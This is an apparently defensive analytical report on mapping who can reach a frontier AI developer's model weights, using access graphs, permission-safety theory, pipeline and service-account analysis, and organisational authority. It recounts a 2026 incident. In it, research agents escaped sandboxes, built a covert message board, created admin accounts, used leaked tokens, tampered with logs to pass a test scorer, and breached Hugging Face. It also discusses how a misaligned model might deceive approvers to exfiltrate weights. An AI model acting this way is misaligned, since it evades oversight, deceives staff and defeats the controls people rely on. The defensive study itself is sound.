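For Ines, the invented test engineer, the first round adds the permissions of the service account that runs her test script, including read access to the checkpoint. If the account could also read a stored password for the backup system, another round would add the backups. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) describes a similar route in a simulated organisation with 250 users and 45 roles. A developer named Alice should have access only to development data, but one role unintentionally inherits from another, and this chain of roles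 gives her access to production data.

Some steps have several requirements that must all be met, and the analyst marks these as joint conditions. For example, a two-party approval needs a request from one person and an approval from another, and the condition must refer to people, not accounts. Joint conditions can also combine permissions. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an insider who wants to steal the chief executive's email must be able both to read it and to save or print it somewhere they can physically reach.

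By design, the graph does not model people losing permissions. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, describe an employee, Bob, who places an order, loses his permission to order goods, then receives permission to authorise payments and pays for his own order. A check of current permissions would never have found a problem, because Bob never had both permissions at the same time. An engineer could similarly request a copy of the weights, move to the approvers' group and approve the request.

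A graph that lets Bob keep everything he could ever obtain will catch this, but it will also produce some false alarms. For instance, it will show someone with the permissions of two groups even if the company's software would make her leave one before joining the other. The analyst can investigate such a case and dismiss it. The company's systems can also prevent the original problem by cancelling a person's open requests whenever their permissions change or by recording who took each step.

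### The smallest sufficient group

The access graph gives an exact definition of *k*(*a*), the size of the smallest group that can carry out action *a*. For a group of people *S*, let *R*(*S*) be everything the group can reach by pooling its access. This includes any joint step for which the group contains enough different people. Then

*k*(*a*) = the smallest |*S*| for which *a* is in *R*(*S*).

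Testing whether *k*(*a*) is at least 2 is easy. The analyst takes each employee in turn, assumes that nobody else will help, and calculates what that employee can reach. Each calculation covers all eight sensitive actions at once, so a company with 2,000 employees needs only 2,000 calculations, which a computer can run every night.

Joint conditions make it harder to find the exact value when it is above 1. If every step needed only one thing, anything a group could reach, one of its members could reach alone, so the answer would always be one person or nobody. With joint conditions, combinations of people matter, and 2,000 employees form 1,999,000 pairs and more than 1.3 billion groups of three.

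Finding the smallest group that can export a checkpoint means considering all the requirements together, because one person may meet several of them. Suppose that exporting a checkpoint requires a copy of the encrypted file, the decryption key and an open network connection. Ana and Ben can each get the file, Ben and Caro can each get the key, and Caro and Ana can each open the connection. An analyst who chose Ana for the file, Ben for the key and Caro for the connection would count three people, although Ana and Ben are enough. The smallest group is easy to find with three requirements, but no known method is fast in every case when there are dozens.

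Li and colleagues studied this problem for policies under which no group of *k* − 1 users may together have every permission for a sensitive task. They proved that checking such a policy directly is coNP-complete. Anyone can quickly show that the policy fails by naming a group that breaks it, but showing that it holds may require searching an enormous number of groups. For *k* = 2 the groups to check are single users, so the two-person premise avoids this difficulty, but a developer claiming that three or four people are necessary would face it.

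Even then, the worst case may not arise. Li and colleagues show that a related problem, checking whether rules against holding conflicting roles enforce such a policy, can be turned into a standard logic problem that has good software for solving it. A developer could do the same with its access graph and limit the search to groups of three or four.

### An example with 79 people

In a hypothetical example, a developer's documented map lists 12 people who may read the weights of its newest model. Each needs another reader's approval, so according to the map, the smallest group that can read the weights is two people. The access graph adds three groups that the map leaves out.

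| Group | People | How they can read the weights | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed readers | 12 | Request access, with another reader's approval | 2 |
| Identity administrators | 4 | Switch off the approval rule and join the readers | 1 |
| Release engineers | 60 | Change the release pipeline, which reads the weights, with another engineer's review | 2 |
| Repository administrators | 3 | Change the same pipeline and skip the review | 1 |

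If nobody belongs to more than one group, 79 people have some route to the weights, and seven of them can act alone, so the smallest sufficient group is one person, not two. None of the seven is on the documented map, so a reviewer who interviewed all 12 listed readers and confirmed that each follows the approval rule would learn nothing about the people who can bypass the two-person requirement.

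To make the smallest sufficient group two people again, the developer has to close every route that one person can take alone. The table compares several changes.

| Change | People with a route | Can act alone | Smallest sufficient group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 7 | 1 |
| Cut the listed readers from 12 to 2 | 69 | 7 | 1 |
| Require two administrators for identity changes | 79 | 3 | 1 |
| Stop anyone from skipping pipeline reviews | 79 | 4 | 1 |
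| Require two administrators and stop skipped reviews | 79 | 0 | 2 |
| Require two administrators and remove the pipeline's access to the weights | 16 | 0 | 2 |

Cutting the list of readers does not restore the premise, but either of the last two changes does. Removing the pipeline's access is better where the release process can work without it, because it also leaves far fewer pairs of people for a model to deceive. The 12 readers form only 66 pairs, but if the pipeline stays connected, any two of the 60 release engineers are enough, and that group alone forms 1,770 pairs.

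Each fix also has to cover more than the setting that exposed the problem. Suppose the developer requires a second administrator only for switching off the approval rule. One identity administrator could still create a second account, add both accounts to the readers' group and approve her own request. She could also reset the passwords of two readers, or join the repository administrators and skip the pipeline review. The two-administrator rule therefore has to cover new accounts, group membership and password resets as well. Similarly, a ban on skipping reviews achieves little if a repository administrator can lift it alone. The analyst should rebuild the graph after every fix, because closing the shortest route often reveals a longer one.

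### What the mathematics allows

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no program can determine, for every system of permissions, whether it is safe. The paper represents a system as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell contains the rights that the user or program has over the object. Commands check for certain rights and then add or delete rights, or create or destroy rows and columns. A system is safe for a given right if no sequence of commands could put that right into a cell that did not have it before.

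They then showed that such a table can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each row represents one square of the machine's memory tape, and the commands reproduce its moves. A particular right appears in a new cell exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can tell for every machine whether it will reach that state, so the safety question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it for every system.

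Imitating any possible machine takes a table that can grow without limit, but a real company has a limited number of accounts and files. Harrison and colleagues proved that the question can be answered when nothing new can be created, though the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the table. They also stressed that their result does not rule out proving that a particular system is safe, or finding methods for whole classes of systems.

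The access graph avoids the problem by simplifying. It never removes a permission, and it can treat every account a person might create as belonging to that person, so it cannot grow forever. The graph may show routes that don't exist, but it won't miss a real one as long as it includes every system and no step depends on somebody lacking a permission.

Joint conditions also cause difficulty here. Harrison and colleagues found that the safety question can always be answered for systems in which each command makes only one change. But answering it for any set of such commands is an NP-complete problem, so some cases almost certainly take exponential time. In their argument, a single command checks whether *k* items are all connected to one another, and finding such a set in a large network is a well-known hard problem. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara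 and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper, including one in the proof that this problem is no harder than NP, which they corrected.

For an analyst, the most useful part of the 1976 paper may be its advice on whom to leave out of the test. An owner can always give away rights to her own file, so a test that includes her will report every file as unsafe. Harrison and colleagues therefore recommend first removing "reliable" people, whom the owner trusts not to pass the right on. That advice does not suit a safety case about manipulation, because such a case assumes that any employee might be deceived. The analyst should instead test one employee at a time, keeping all the automated systems in the graph and removing everybody else.

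The take-grant model has much narrower rules and can be analysed quickly. Someone with a "take" right over an account can copy any right the account has. Someone with a "grant" right over it can pass it any right of their own. Two other rules let people create new items and remove rights. Editing a script that runs under a service account resembles taking, and adding a colleague to a group resembles granting. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the graph.

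Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, counted how many people have to act for a particular recipient to obtain a right. He linked two people if one can put a right somewhere that the other can take it from. The smallest possible conspiracy consists of the people on the shortest chain of links between the recipient's side and the right. His method compares every pair of users, so 2,000 users require about two million comparisons.

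This quantity differs slightly from *k*(*a*), because a person who can already read the weights needs no conspirators. It is useful when the recipient is the model itself. A developer could ask how many employees would have to act before the account the model runs under could read the model's weights. Snyder also defined a form of theft that fits manipulation well, in which the owner of a right never gives that right away but may help in other ways, since the owner "could be duped into participating".

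Exactly one person carries out each take-grant rule, so the model has no direct equivalent of a two-party approval. An analyst can still use it by assuming that one person could complete each joint step. The resulting count of people needed to reach the weights may be too low but won't be too high, so a result of two or more would be reassuring. Extended versions of the model can describe real computers. *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, used one to look for weaknesses in an existing system and concluded that the approach works.

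### Routes missing from the graph

In practice, incomplete data is a more serious problem than undecidability. A correct calculation can still miss a route if nobody exported the settings of a system along it. The templates by Hu and colleagues cover only AWS, but a frontier developer may keep weights with several cloud companies. A route could begin in a code repository, pass through one company's cloud and end in another's. Analyzing the three systems separately would show only part of the route each time, and each part would look harmless on its own.

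Outside auditors may receive even less data than the developer's own analysts, because a full export of permissions is sensitive. Hu and colleagues built a second tool for this situation. It starts from whatever the customer chooses to disclose, then queries the customer about specific permissions, and the customer may decline to answer. An auditor could use such a tool to prove that a route exists, since the proof needs only the permissions along that route. But the auditor could not confirm the two-person premise from a partial graph, because that would require showing that no route exists.

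Some routes to the weights don't appear in the configured permissions. Bishop and colleagues point out that a person can read a file by reassembling it directly from the disk or by reading temporary copies in memory. For weights, the people with such access include technicians who replace drives and engineers who can inspect a processor's memory while a model is running. The analyst has to add these arrows by hand, using building-access records and interviews. Bishop and colleagues also mention an administrator's home computer, through which anyone in her house or at the repair shop can get her access. They suggest using the administrator as a stand-in for all these people, so that the analysis of her account covers them too.

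Software flaws create access that no administrator granted. In an incident OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed in 2026, a group of AI agents broke into OpenAI's research systems and another company's production systems. According to Greg Brockman in *The Defender's Window*, the agents combined previously unknown flaws with passwords and other credentials that had leaked online. A graph built from permissions the day before would not have included the flaws or the leaked credentials.

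The developer can test how much damage an unknown flaw would do, even though it can't list such flaws. The analyst assumes one system has failed, adds arrows from its ordinary users to everything the system controls, and calculates *k*(*a*) again. Repeating this for each system shows where one flaw would let one employee reach the weights. The developer should repair those systems first, monitor them most closely, or add a second barrier that doesn't depend on the same software.

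### Using AI models to look for excessive permissions

Brockman, OpenAI's president, writes in his August 2026 account that the company's models continuously look for possible attack paths through its systems, including "overly privileged identities" and "unintentional trust boundaries". Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* describes these more plainly as excessive permissions and unintended connections between systems. OpenAI also uses the search to test whether its systems have the security properties it believes they have. One such property could be that no single employee can read the weights, though Brockman doesn't list the properties.

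A model has an advantage over a fixed set of templates because it can read scripts, documentation and configuration files that were never written for an access analysis. It might find, for example, a password for the backup store in a maintenance script. The analyst could then check the finding, add an arrow to the graph and use it to recalculate every employee's access.

Brockman gives no figures for OpenAI's own systems, so it is unclear how many routes the models miss. His only numbers are for his personal website, where a publicly available model found 13 security problems in about 15 minutes. That was fast, but the site is simple, and nobody knows how many more problems a longer search would have found.

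Brockman also says that OpenAI is designing its systems so that several independent controls would have to fail at once before a catastrophe. This resembles the two-person premise but requires several controls rather than several people. The difference matters if one person administers two of the controls. For example, an identity administrator might be able to switch off both the approval rule and the alarm that reports unapproved access.

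Automated search also creates a risk. To search well, the model needs to read permissions from across the company, and it produces a list of the employees who can reach the weights and how. A misaligned model could use that list to decide whom to deceive, or omit the route it planned to use. The developer can reduce this risk by searching with a different model from the one whose weights are being protected, and by giving it read-only access and no way to contact staff outside the security team. The developer should also run the ordinary graph calculation separately, so that it finds any route visible in the permissions data even if the model omits it.

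## Service accounts, build pipelines and AI agents

Software usually loads a frontier model's weights through service accounts, and the employees who write or configure that software decide what those accounts do. This is why Ines could reach the weights through her test script. To know who can reach its weights, a developer therefore has to find out who controls each automated account, including those its AI agents use.

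### From an engineer's edit to the loaded weights

A CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous deployment) pipeline automatically builds, tests and releases code. Each part of the pipeline proves which account it runs under by presenting a secret, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a token (a string of characters that works like a pass). Suppose Ravi, an engineer at Ines's employer, wants to speed up the serving software, which copies the weights into the processors' memory and answers users' requests. His change goes through six stages.

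| Stage | Account that acts | Secret it holds | Who can direct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | Ravi's own account | Token for the code repository, stored on his laptop | Ravi; staff who can install software on his laptop |
| Review | Merge account | Token that can change the main version of the code | An author and a reviewer together; repository administrators, who set the review rule |
| Build | Build account | Key that signs the finished program | Anyone who can edit the build instructions; administrators of the build machines; publishers of outside packages |
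| Test | Test account | Token that can read the weights | Testers who can edit the test script; pipeline administrators; anyone who supplies test cases |
| Release | Release account | Token that can change what runs on the public service | Two release managers together; anyone who can edit the release settings |
| Load | Serving account | Token that obtains the key for decrypting the weights | Everyone whose code goes into the serving software; cluster administrators |

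Only the test account and the serving account access the weights. Neither Ravi nor his reviewer has permission to read them, but the serving account will run whatever code the two of them agree on. The signature from the build stage proves only that the build account produced the program. It would still be valid if somebody had altered the build instructions or tampered with an outside package.

Many pipelines test a proposed change before anyone reviews it, so that the reviewer can see whether it works. If the test account can read the weights, Ravi's code runs with access to them before a second person has looked at it. According to OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident, AI agents opened a draft change in a private code repository belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Opening the draft made the repository's automated workflow run the agents'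 code, although nobody merged the change.

In the earlier example of 79 people, 60 release engineers could change a pipeline only with a colleague's review. If the pipeline ran their changes before the review, each of them could reach the weights alone. The developer can prevent this by testing unreviewed code under an account that can read only a small stand-in model, and running the code on the real weights only after approval.

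### Who controls an automated account

Authority over an automated account belongs to everyone who can change its code, settings, inputs or credentials. For a service account *s*, the people who can direct it are

*D*(*s*) = *D*<sub>code</sub> ∪ *D*<sub>settings</sub> ∪ *D*<sub>inputs</sub> ∪ *D*<sub>credentials</sub>

In the access graph, each of them gets an arrow to *s*, or a joint condition where a change needs a reviewer.

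Control over code is the easiest kind to recognise. Pipeline settings determine which script runs, which account it runs under and who may start it, so a pipeline administrator can direct an account without writing any code. Somebody who obtains the account's secret can act as the account without using the pipeline, from any machine that accepts the secret.

Control through inputs is less obvious, because a program should treat a data file as data. But some file formats for model weights can contain code that runs when software opens the file. In the July incident, Hugging Face's servers disclosed production credentials when they processed a data file that the agents had uploaded. The problem is worse for AI agents, because they read instructions and information in the same form. Anyone who can write a document, web page or message that an agent will read may be able to direct the agent.

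The four groups must also include people who act through other accounts. The build account produces the program that the serving account runs, so anyone who can direct the build account can also direct the serving account. Across the whole pipeline, the people who can direct the serving account may include much of the engineering staff.

A list of everyone with some control over a service account may be too long to be useful. The analyst can shorten it by recording what each kind of control allows. For example, a researcher who can only choose among three fixed tests can't make the test account copy anything, so the analyst can remove her from the list, but only after somebody has checked that her choice is that narrow.

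### Connections and credentials in the July 2026 incident

Companies that sell software for managing machine accounts publish high counts of such accounts. These figures are a reason for a developer to count its own, but the companies profit from alarm, and the figures don't show how many accounts lack an owner or share a password. The July incident provides more specific evidence about one frontier developer.

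OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and it ran the agents in isolated sandboxes. But the agents reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI describes the break-in as a by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the tests. It attributes most of the activity to a research model it had trained to be persistent and never intended to release.

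The sandboxes were supposed to be separate, but all of them could reach an internal package service, which supplied software so that agents would not have to download it from the internet. A map of intended access would have listed this as permission to fetch packages. But the agents could also write to the service and read what others had written, and they used it as a message board. They later exploited flaws in the service to reach the internet.

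METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms the use of this unsanctioned channel. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), puts the number of agents at about 1,200 between 7 and 13 July in a summary under the same title. A single writable service shared by 1,200 sandboxes lets any of 719,400 pairs communicate, even if the map shows no connection between them. An analyst should therefore record everything a shared service lets its users do, including functions nobody meant them to use.

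The incident also involved each of the common failures in an inventory of automated accounts. The first is an account without an owner, usually the result of an employee leaving or a project ending. At OpenAI, the models created such accounts themselves, and responders removed 22 of these administrator accounts on 20 July. An access review that matched live accounts to named owners would have exposed them.

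Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a credential for the package service by design, and the agents had earlier used it to build their first message board without exploiting any flaw. When workloads share a credential, the service's logs may not show which of them acted, and the developer can't cancel it for one without cutting off the rest. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, after finding an administrator-level compromise of the service.

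Credentials can also stay valid after the task they were made for is finished. The agents found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public data set, all with write permission. They also obtained tokens for OpenAI's package service that were valid for a year. Training engineers at Ines's employer receive approvals that last only eight hours, but a limit like that gains a developer little if its software holds access for a year.

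Copies of secrets are hard to find because software leaves them in logs, caches and backups. On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different model, found key material that earlier activity had left in a part of the package service open to anyone on the network. They used it to regain administrator access. The key could produce new credentials, so cancelling the old ones would not have kept the agents out. A map should give such keys their own entries, and the developer has to replace the key itself after a leak.

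The same agents then obtained tokens for OpenAI's secrets system, its cloud identity system and the CI platform of its research environment. OpenAI says this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The activity matters for mapping authority because such systems control what other accounts may do. Administrator access to a package service was a step towards all three, though the service would look unimportant on a list of systems that hold weights.

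The remaining failure was in the package service, which another company, JFrog, had written. The agents found previously unknown flaws in it, and one group also made it store their own program under the name of a trusted one. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the substitute, but whoever controls a package store can decide what the build account installs. The developer can reduce the risk by specifying an exact version of each package and having the build account compare each package's cryptographic fingerprint with one stored elsewhere.

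OpenAI also had difficulty accounting for copies of the model. Its staff reported that all workloads of the research model's family had been shut down and the weights locked down by 23 July. They then found another checkpoint, which was little used, and shut it down on 29 July. Since a well-resourced company missed this checkpoint during an urgent search, a routine inventory could miss one for longer.

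The evidence on accounts and credentials comes from OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. METR reviewed the agents' behaviour, so its review is not an independent check of the infrastructure. The systems belonged to a research environment, and few employees would attack a package service as persistently as these agents did. The incident shows that these failures can combine at a company with a large security team, but a single case can't establish how common they are.

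### AI agents as principals

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a command line. It needs permissions to do so, and a developer can provide them in three ways.

| Whose permissions the agent uses | What it can do | What the logs show |
|---|---|---|
| Those of the employee who started it | Everything the employee can do | The employee's name |
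| Those of an account shared by many agents | Everything that any of the agents' tasks needs | The shared account |
| Those of its own account | Only what both the agent and the employee may do | The agent, the task and the employee |

The first arrangement is convenient because nobody has to set up new permissions. It also removes the need for manipulation. A misaligned model running under Ines's account could edit her test script and copy the weights without deceiving her or anyone else, and the logs would point to her. Under the third arrangement, the agent's permissions are the overlap between two sets:

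*P*<sub>task</sub> = *P*<sub>agent</sub> ∩ *P*<sub>employee</sub>

If Ines can edit the test script but the agent's own account can only read it, the agent can't change it. She also can't use an agent with wider access to do something she isn't allowed to do herself.

AI agents also change the test for the single-employee argument, which usually assumes that nobody else will help the employee. A model that has deceived her would help, and it may have its own access. For example, if a developer lets an AI reviewer give the second approval on routine code changes, the model could deceive an employee into writing a change and then approve it. The change would pass a two-person rule with only one person involved.

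Copies of one model may also help one another, as the agents in the July incident did across supposedly separate sandboxes. The analyst should therefore pool the access of every agent that runs on the model. If *M* is the set of those agents, the developer has to show that

*a* is not in *R*(*M* ∪ {*x*}) for any employee *x*

for each catastrophic action *a*. Here *R* counts an agent's approval wherever the system would accept it. The developer should also run the calculation with no employee at all, to find any action that the agents could take by themselves.

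Logs help only if the agents can't alter them and somebody acts on what they show. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs to make the test's scorer accept their cheating. An agent's account should therefore have no permission to change or delete its own records, and different people should administer the log store and the agents.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, for instance, a monitoring tool reported unusual network activity, which responders traced to agents in a test. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI has since begun building tools that can halt agents by type, task or workload, and it plans to clarify who may decide to pause them. A map of authority also needs to record who may pause agents, because an alert is of little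 use to someone who doesn't know whether they may switch the agent off.

### What an assistant helps an employee find

Many companies give their staff an AI assistant that searches internal messages, calendars, documents and code. If the assistant has its own broad access and answers everybody, each user in effect gains that access. A better assistant checks the user's permissions before it opens anything. Even then, it can find files that somebody shared too widely years ago and that nobody would have found by browsing.

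In October 2026, the US Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with intercepting conversations through a recording device hidden in an executive conference room. Prosecutors allege that he first ran this kind of search, using a productivity tool to look up offices, meeting rooms, calendars and where executives met, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*. He has pleaded not guilty, and no court has tested the allegations at trial.

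According to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian article based on *Financial Times* reporting, prosecutors claim that the engineer repeatedly asked Codex, an OpenAI tool, about the company's meetings with a Saudi ministry and a Saudi AI company. He allegedly also asked for related internal context, such as Slack messages.

The only charge against the engineer concerns the recordings, not stolen weights. OpenAI said in October that it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). A judge granted him bail in November, a week after prosecutors said they were not aware of any evidence of espionage or stolen trade secrets, The Times of Israel reported in *US judge orders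 release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the bail hearing, however, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

If the allegations about the searches are true, the tool could have helped him without giving him any new access, just by gathering scattered information. The same would apply to an employee who asked which scripts run under accounts that can read checkpoints. Ines knows about one such script from her work, but an assistant that can search the code might list all of them in a minute. The smallest sufficient group would stay the same size, but many more people would know how to use the access they already have, and a model could use the same information to direct them.

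A developer can keep records of what staff ask an assistant and look for questions of this kind, but the records identify only an account. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, prosecutors attribute a separate set of questions, about how to build the recorder, to the engineer, although they came from his wife's chatbot account.

### An entry for an automated account

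The documented map of Ines's employer lists the six testers who may run the finished model, but not the account that runs it for them. A full entry for the test account might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Test the finished model before release |
| Owner | Head of testing; the head of infrastructure takes over if the post is vacant |
| Weights it can reach | Finished model on the test cluster (read and copy) |
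| Who can change its code | Ines and five other testers, without review |
| Who can change its settings | Two pipeline administrators, each acting alone |
| Who can supply its inputs | 14 researchers, whose test cases may contain code |
| Who can obtain its credential | Three administrators of the secrets system, one of whom is also a pipeline administrator |
| Secret | One token, used by no other account and valid for a year |
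| Known copies of the secret | None outside the secrets system, after a search on 1 October |
| Connections | Reads from the package store; writes to a shared results folder |
| Outside software | 40 public packages at fixed versions |
| AI agents that can direct it | Coding agents of two testers, running under the testers' accounts |
| Logs | Name of the account and of whoever started the run; the account can't edit them |
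| Who can stop it | Any engineer on call |
| Last used and last reviewed | 6 October; 1 October |
| Expires | 15 November |

The four rows on control list 25 names (6 + 2 + 14 + 3), but one administrator appears twice, so 24 employees can direct the account. Each can do so alone, although the employer's rules require a second person to approve reading checkpoints. The entry also shows a token that will remain valid long after the account's expiry date, a mismatch the owner can correct the same day.

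If the employer accepted test cases only as plain text, and checked that the test script never runs them as code, that would remove the 14 researchers and leave ten people. The employer could then require a second approval for changes to the script, the pipeline settings and the secrets system, so that none of the ten could act alone. But if the approval system only checked for two different accounts, one of the two coding agents could propose a change to the script and the other could approve it, without any person making a decision. The approver should therefore have to touch a physical security key, which an agent working through her account can't do for her.

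## Know-how, influence and custom

A physical security key can prove that a person approved a change, but not that she decided independently. If she approves because a colleague told her to, the system records two people although only one of them decided, and that colleague may hold no permissions. This kind of informal authority has four main sources: know-how that few people have, influence over the people who hold permissions, seniority that makes refusal unlikely, and unwritten customary exceptions.

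### Two approvals but one decision

Suppose that Lena, an engineer at Ines's employer, wrote the software that moves checkpoints between clusters. She has no access to the weights, so when a transfer fails, she sends a list of commands to an engineer who does, and a second engineer approves the transfer. Neither of them understands the commands well enough to notice an extra line that sends a copy somewhere else, so Lena decides what happens to the weights even though the other two follow the rule.

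Omar's authority comes from influence. He used to run the security team, and colleagues trust his judgement. An engineer who wants to make an unusual request asks him first, and the approver who receives it asks him too. If Omar thinks the request is fine, both go ahead. The approver believes she has checked the request, because she asked someone whose judgement she trusts.

Senior staff can influence even an approver who disagrees with them. For example, the chief scientist might ask a storage engineer to copy an unreleased model to a new cluster before a demonstration. The engineer and the approver both work in her department, and she will have a say in their next promotion, so they may go along with the request even if they suspect it is improper. Better information would help Lena and Omar's colleagues decide for themselves, but it would help the engineer and the approver less, because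 they need to be able to refuse without harming their careers.

Custom can remove the second person from a two-person approval. Suppose that in the busy weeks before a launch, engineers leave their security keys plugged in overnight so that whoever is on shift can finish the approvals. No manager authorised this, and new staff learn the habit from their colleagues. The night-shift engineer can then give both approvals herself, although the access graph still shows that the step needs two people.

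Customs like this rarely become public, but people who spoke to Reuters said that researchers at OpenAI often changed some internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change (Mediafax, *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, 2026). OpenAI says that it periodically checks the security of its internal tools. Both statements could be true, since a periodic check may find a dangerous change only weeks after it took effect. Ines's test script is such a tool, and she needed only one unchecked change to reach the weights.

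### When the person with the information decides

Lena's colleagues have the right to refuse her commands but lack the knowledge to use that right. Aghion and Tirole (1997) built an economic model of this situation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority". In one of their examples, a company's top executives have the right to reject the divisions' projects but often rubber-stamp them.

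The model has a superior, who holds the formal right, and a subordinate, who can only recommend.

1. They can carry out one of several projects, or none. The superior and the subordinate each have a project that would suit them best, but at first neither knows which it is. Some projects are so bad that a person who knows nothing would rather do nothing than pick one at random.
2. Each decides how much effort to spend on finding out. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*.
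3. A subordinate who has found out recommends his own favourite.
4. A superior who has found out chooses her own favourite, whatever he recommends. If she hasn't, she accepts his recommendation, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing.

The subordinate therefore decides whenever he is informed and his superior is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. If he is informed 90% of the time and she investigates half of all cases, he decides 45% of them. If she takes on more work and can investigate only one case in ten, he decides 81%, even though her rights have not changed.

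The model also explains why she investigates so little. Let *B* be what she gains from her favourite project, and let α be the share of *B* that she can expect from his favourite. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, her expected gain is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

so being informed is worth (1 − α*e*)*B* more to her than being uninformed. With a well-informed subordinate (*e* = 0.9) whose aims conflict with hers half the time (α = 0.5), that is 0.55*B*. With an equally well-informed subordinate who nearly always wants the same as she does (α = 0.95), it is only 0.145*B*. It is rational for her to check her best and most loyal people least, and a model that wanted an approval would do well to deceive exactly those people.

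The theory fits laboratory decisions that depend on expert judgement, such as whether a new model is ready for release. The release managers could run their own tests, but Ines has already run hers, and they have other work. Aghion and Tirole name several more conditions that strengthen a subordinate, and most are common at a company racing to launch a product. One is urgency, which they illustrate with outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they become involved only when it arrives. Another is a superior's reputation for leaving small matters alone, which may be how some customary exceptions begin.

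Having several superiors also strengthens the subordinate, because each superior gets only part of the benefit of checking and so has less reason to check. Adding approvers can therefore weaken oversight. Suppose a single approver investigates 20% of requests, so 80% pass unexamined. If the company adds a second approver, and each relies on the other and investigates only 10%, the chance that neither examines a request is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, which is slightly worse than with one approver.

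An expert may also have a reason to keep the approvers uninformed. In an extension of the model, the subordinate can share background knowledge that makes the superior's investigation easier, but he does so only if he expects to gain more from her choosing well than from getting his own way. A developer that relies on Lena to explain her software to the people who check her commands should therefore ask somebody else whether the explanation is complete.

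The theory fits the copying of weights less well. In the basic model, the superior accepts a recommendation because doing nothing is worse for her on average. An approver who refuses a copy loses perhaps a day, while a wrong approval could be catastrophic. Aghion and Tirole show in a footnote that if one of the options would do harm, an uninformed superior can still use her formal right by refusing until the subordinate gives her evidence that rules out the harmful option. This works only for evidence she can verify. An approver can verify a copy's destination, for instance, but an engineer's assurance that the copy is for a safety test is no more reliable than the engineer's own understanding.

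Another difference is that everybody knows in advance that sending weights to an outside machine is wrong. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with the monitoring of wrongs such as embezzlement, where more checking always improves behaviour. In their model, a subordinate who is checked more expects to be overruled, and so puts less effort into finding good projects. A developer should expect this effort to fall when it checks research decisions closely, but hardly at all when it checks where copies of the weights go.

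They also describe an arrangement in which the subordinate acts without asking and the superior can reverse the action afterwards, though with some loss. This suits stopping a training run, which engineers can restart from a checkpoint, but not copying or releasing weights, which nobody can reverse.

Aghion and Tirole's model largely leaves out seniority. Its subordinate gains control because he knows more. The chief scientist may know less about the request than the approvers do, but she gets her way because she can affect their careers. A developer could solve the problem the model describes by giving its approvers excellent information and plenty of time, and they would still be exposed to her influence.

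### Knowledge that resists centralisation

Lena's colleagues could in principle learn what she knows. How hard that would be depends on how much of it she could write down. Physics Today quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has made explicit and perhaps nobody can. Documents and computer files therefore can't fully store or transfer it.

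In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) applied the idea to bomb design, using the historical record and designers' recollections. They concluded that if design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would, in an important but qualified sense, have been uninvented. A country that wanted them again would have to reinvent part of the work rather than simply copy it.

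An American experiment suggests the opposite. According to Nautilus, the Livermore laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about the inner workings of nuclear weapons, gave them only unclassified material, and asked them for a credible design, which they produced. Both findings may be right, because a country needs more than a design to build a working weapon. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of the other requirements, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money and a test site.

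At AI developers, too, some knowledge is on file and some is in people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines how to protect the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. These techniques are valuable because they save computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, the amount needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months.

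A developer can keep weights on a few well-guarded servers, but it can't confine know-how this way. An outsider could learn a training recipe by stealing code, reading internal documents or getting one of its inventors to talk. Many employees also need to know the recipe to do their jobs. Some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in a casual conversation.

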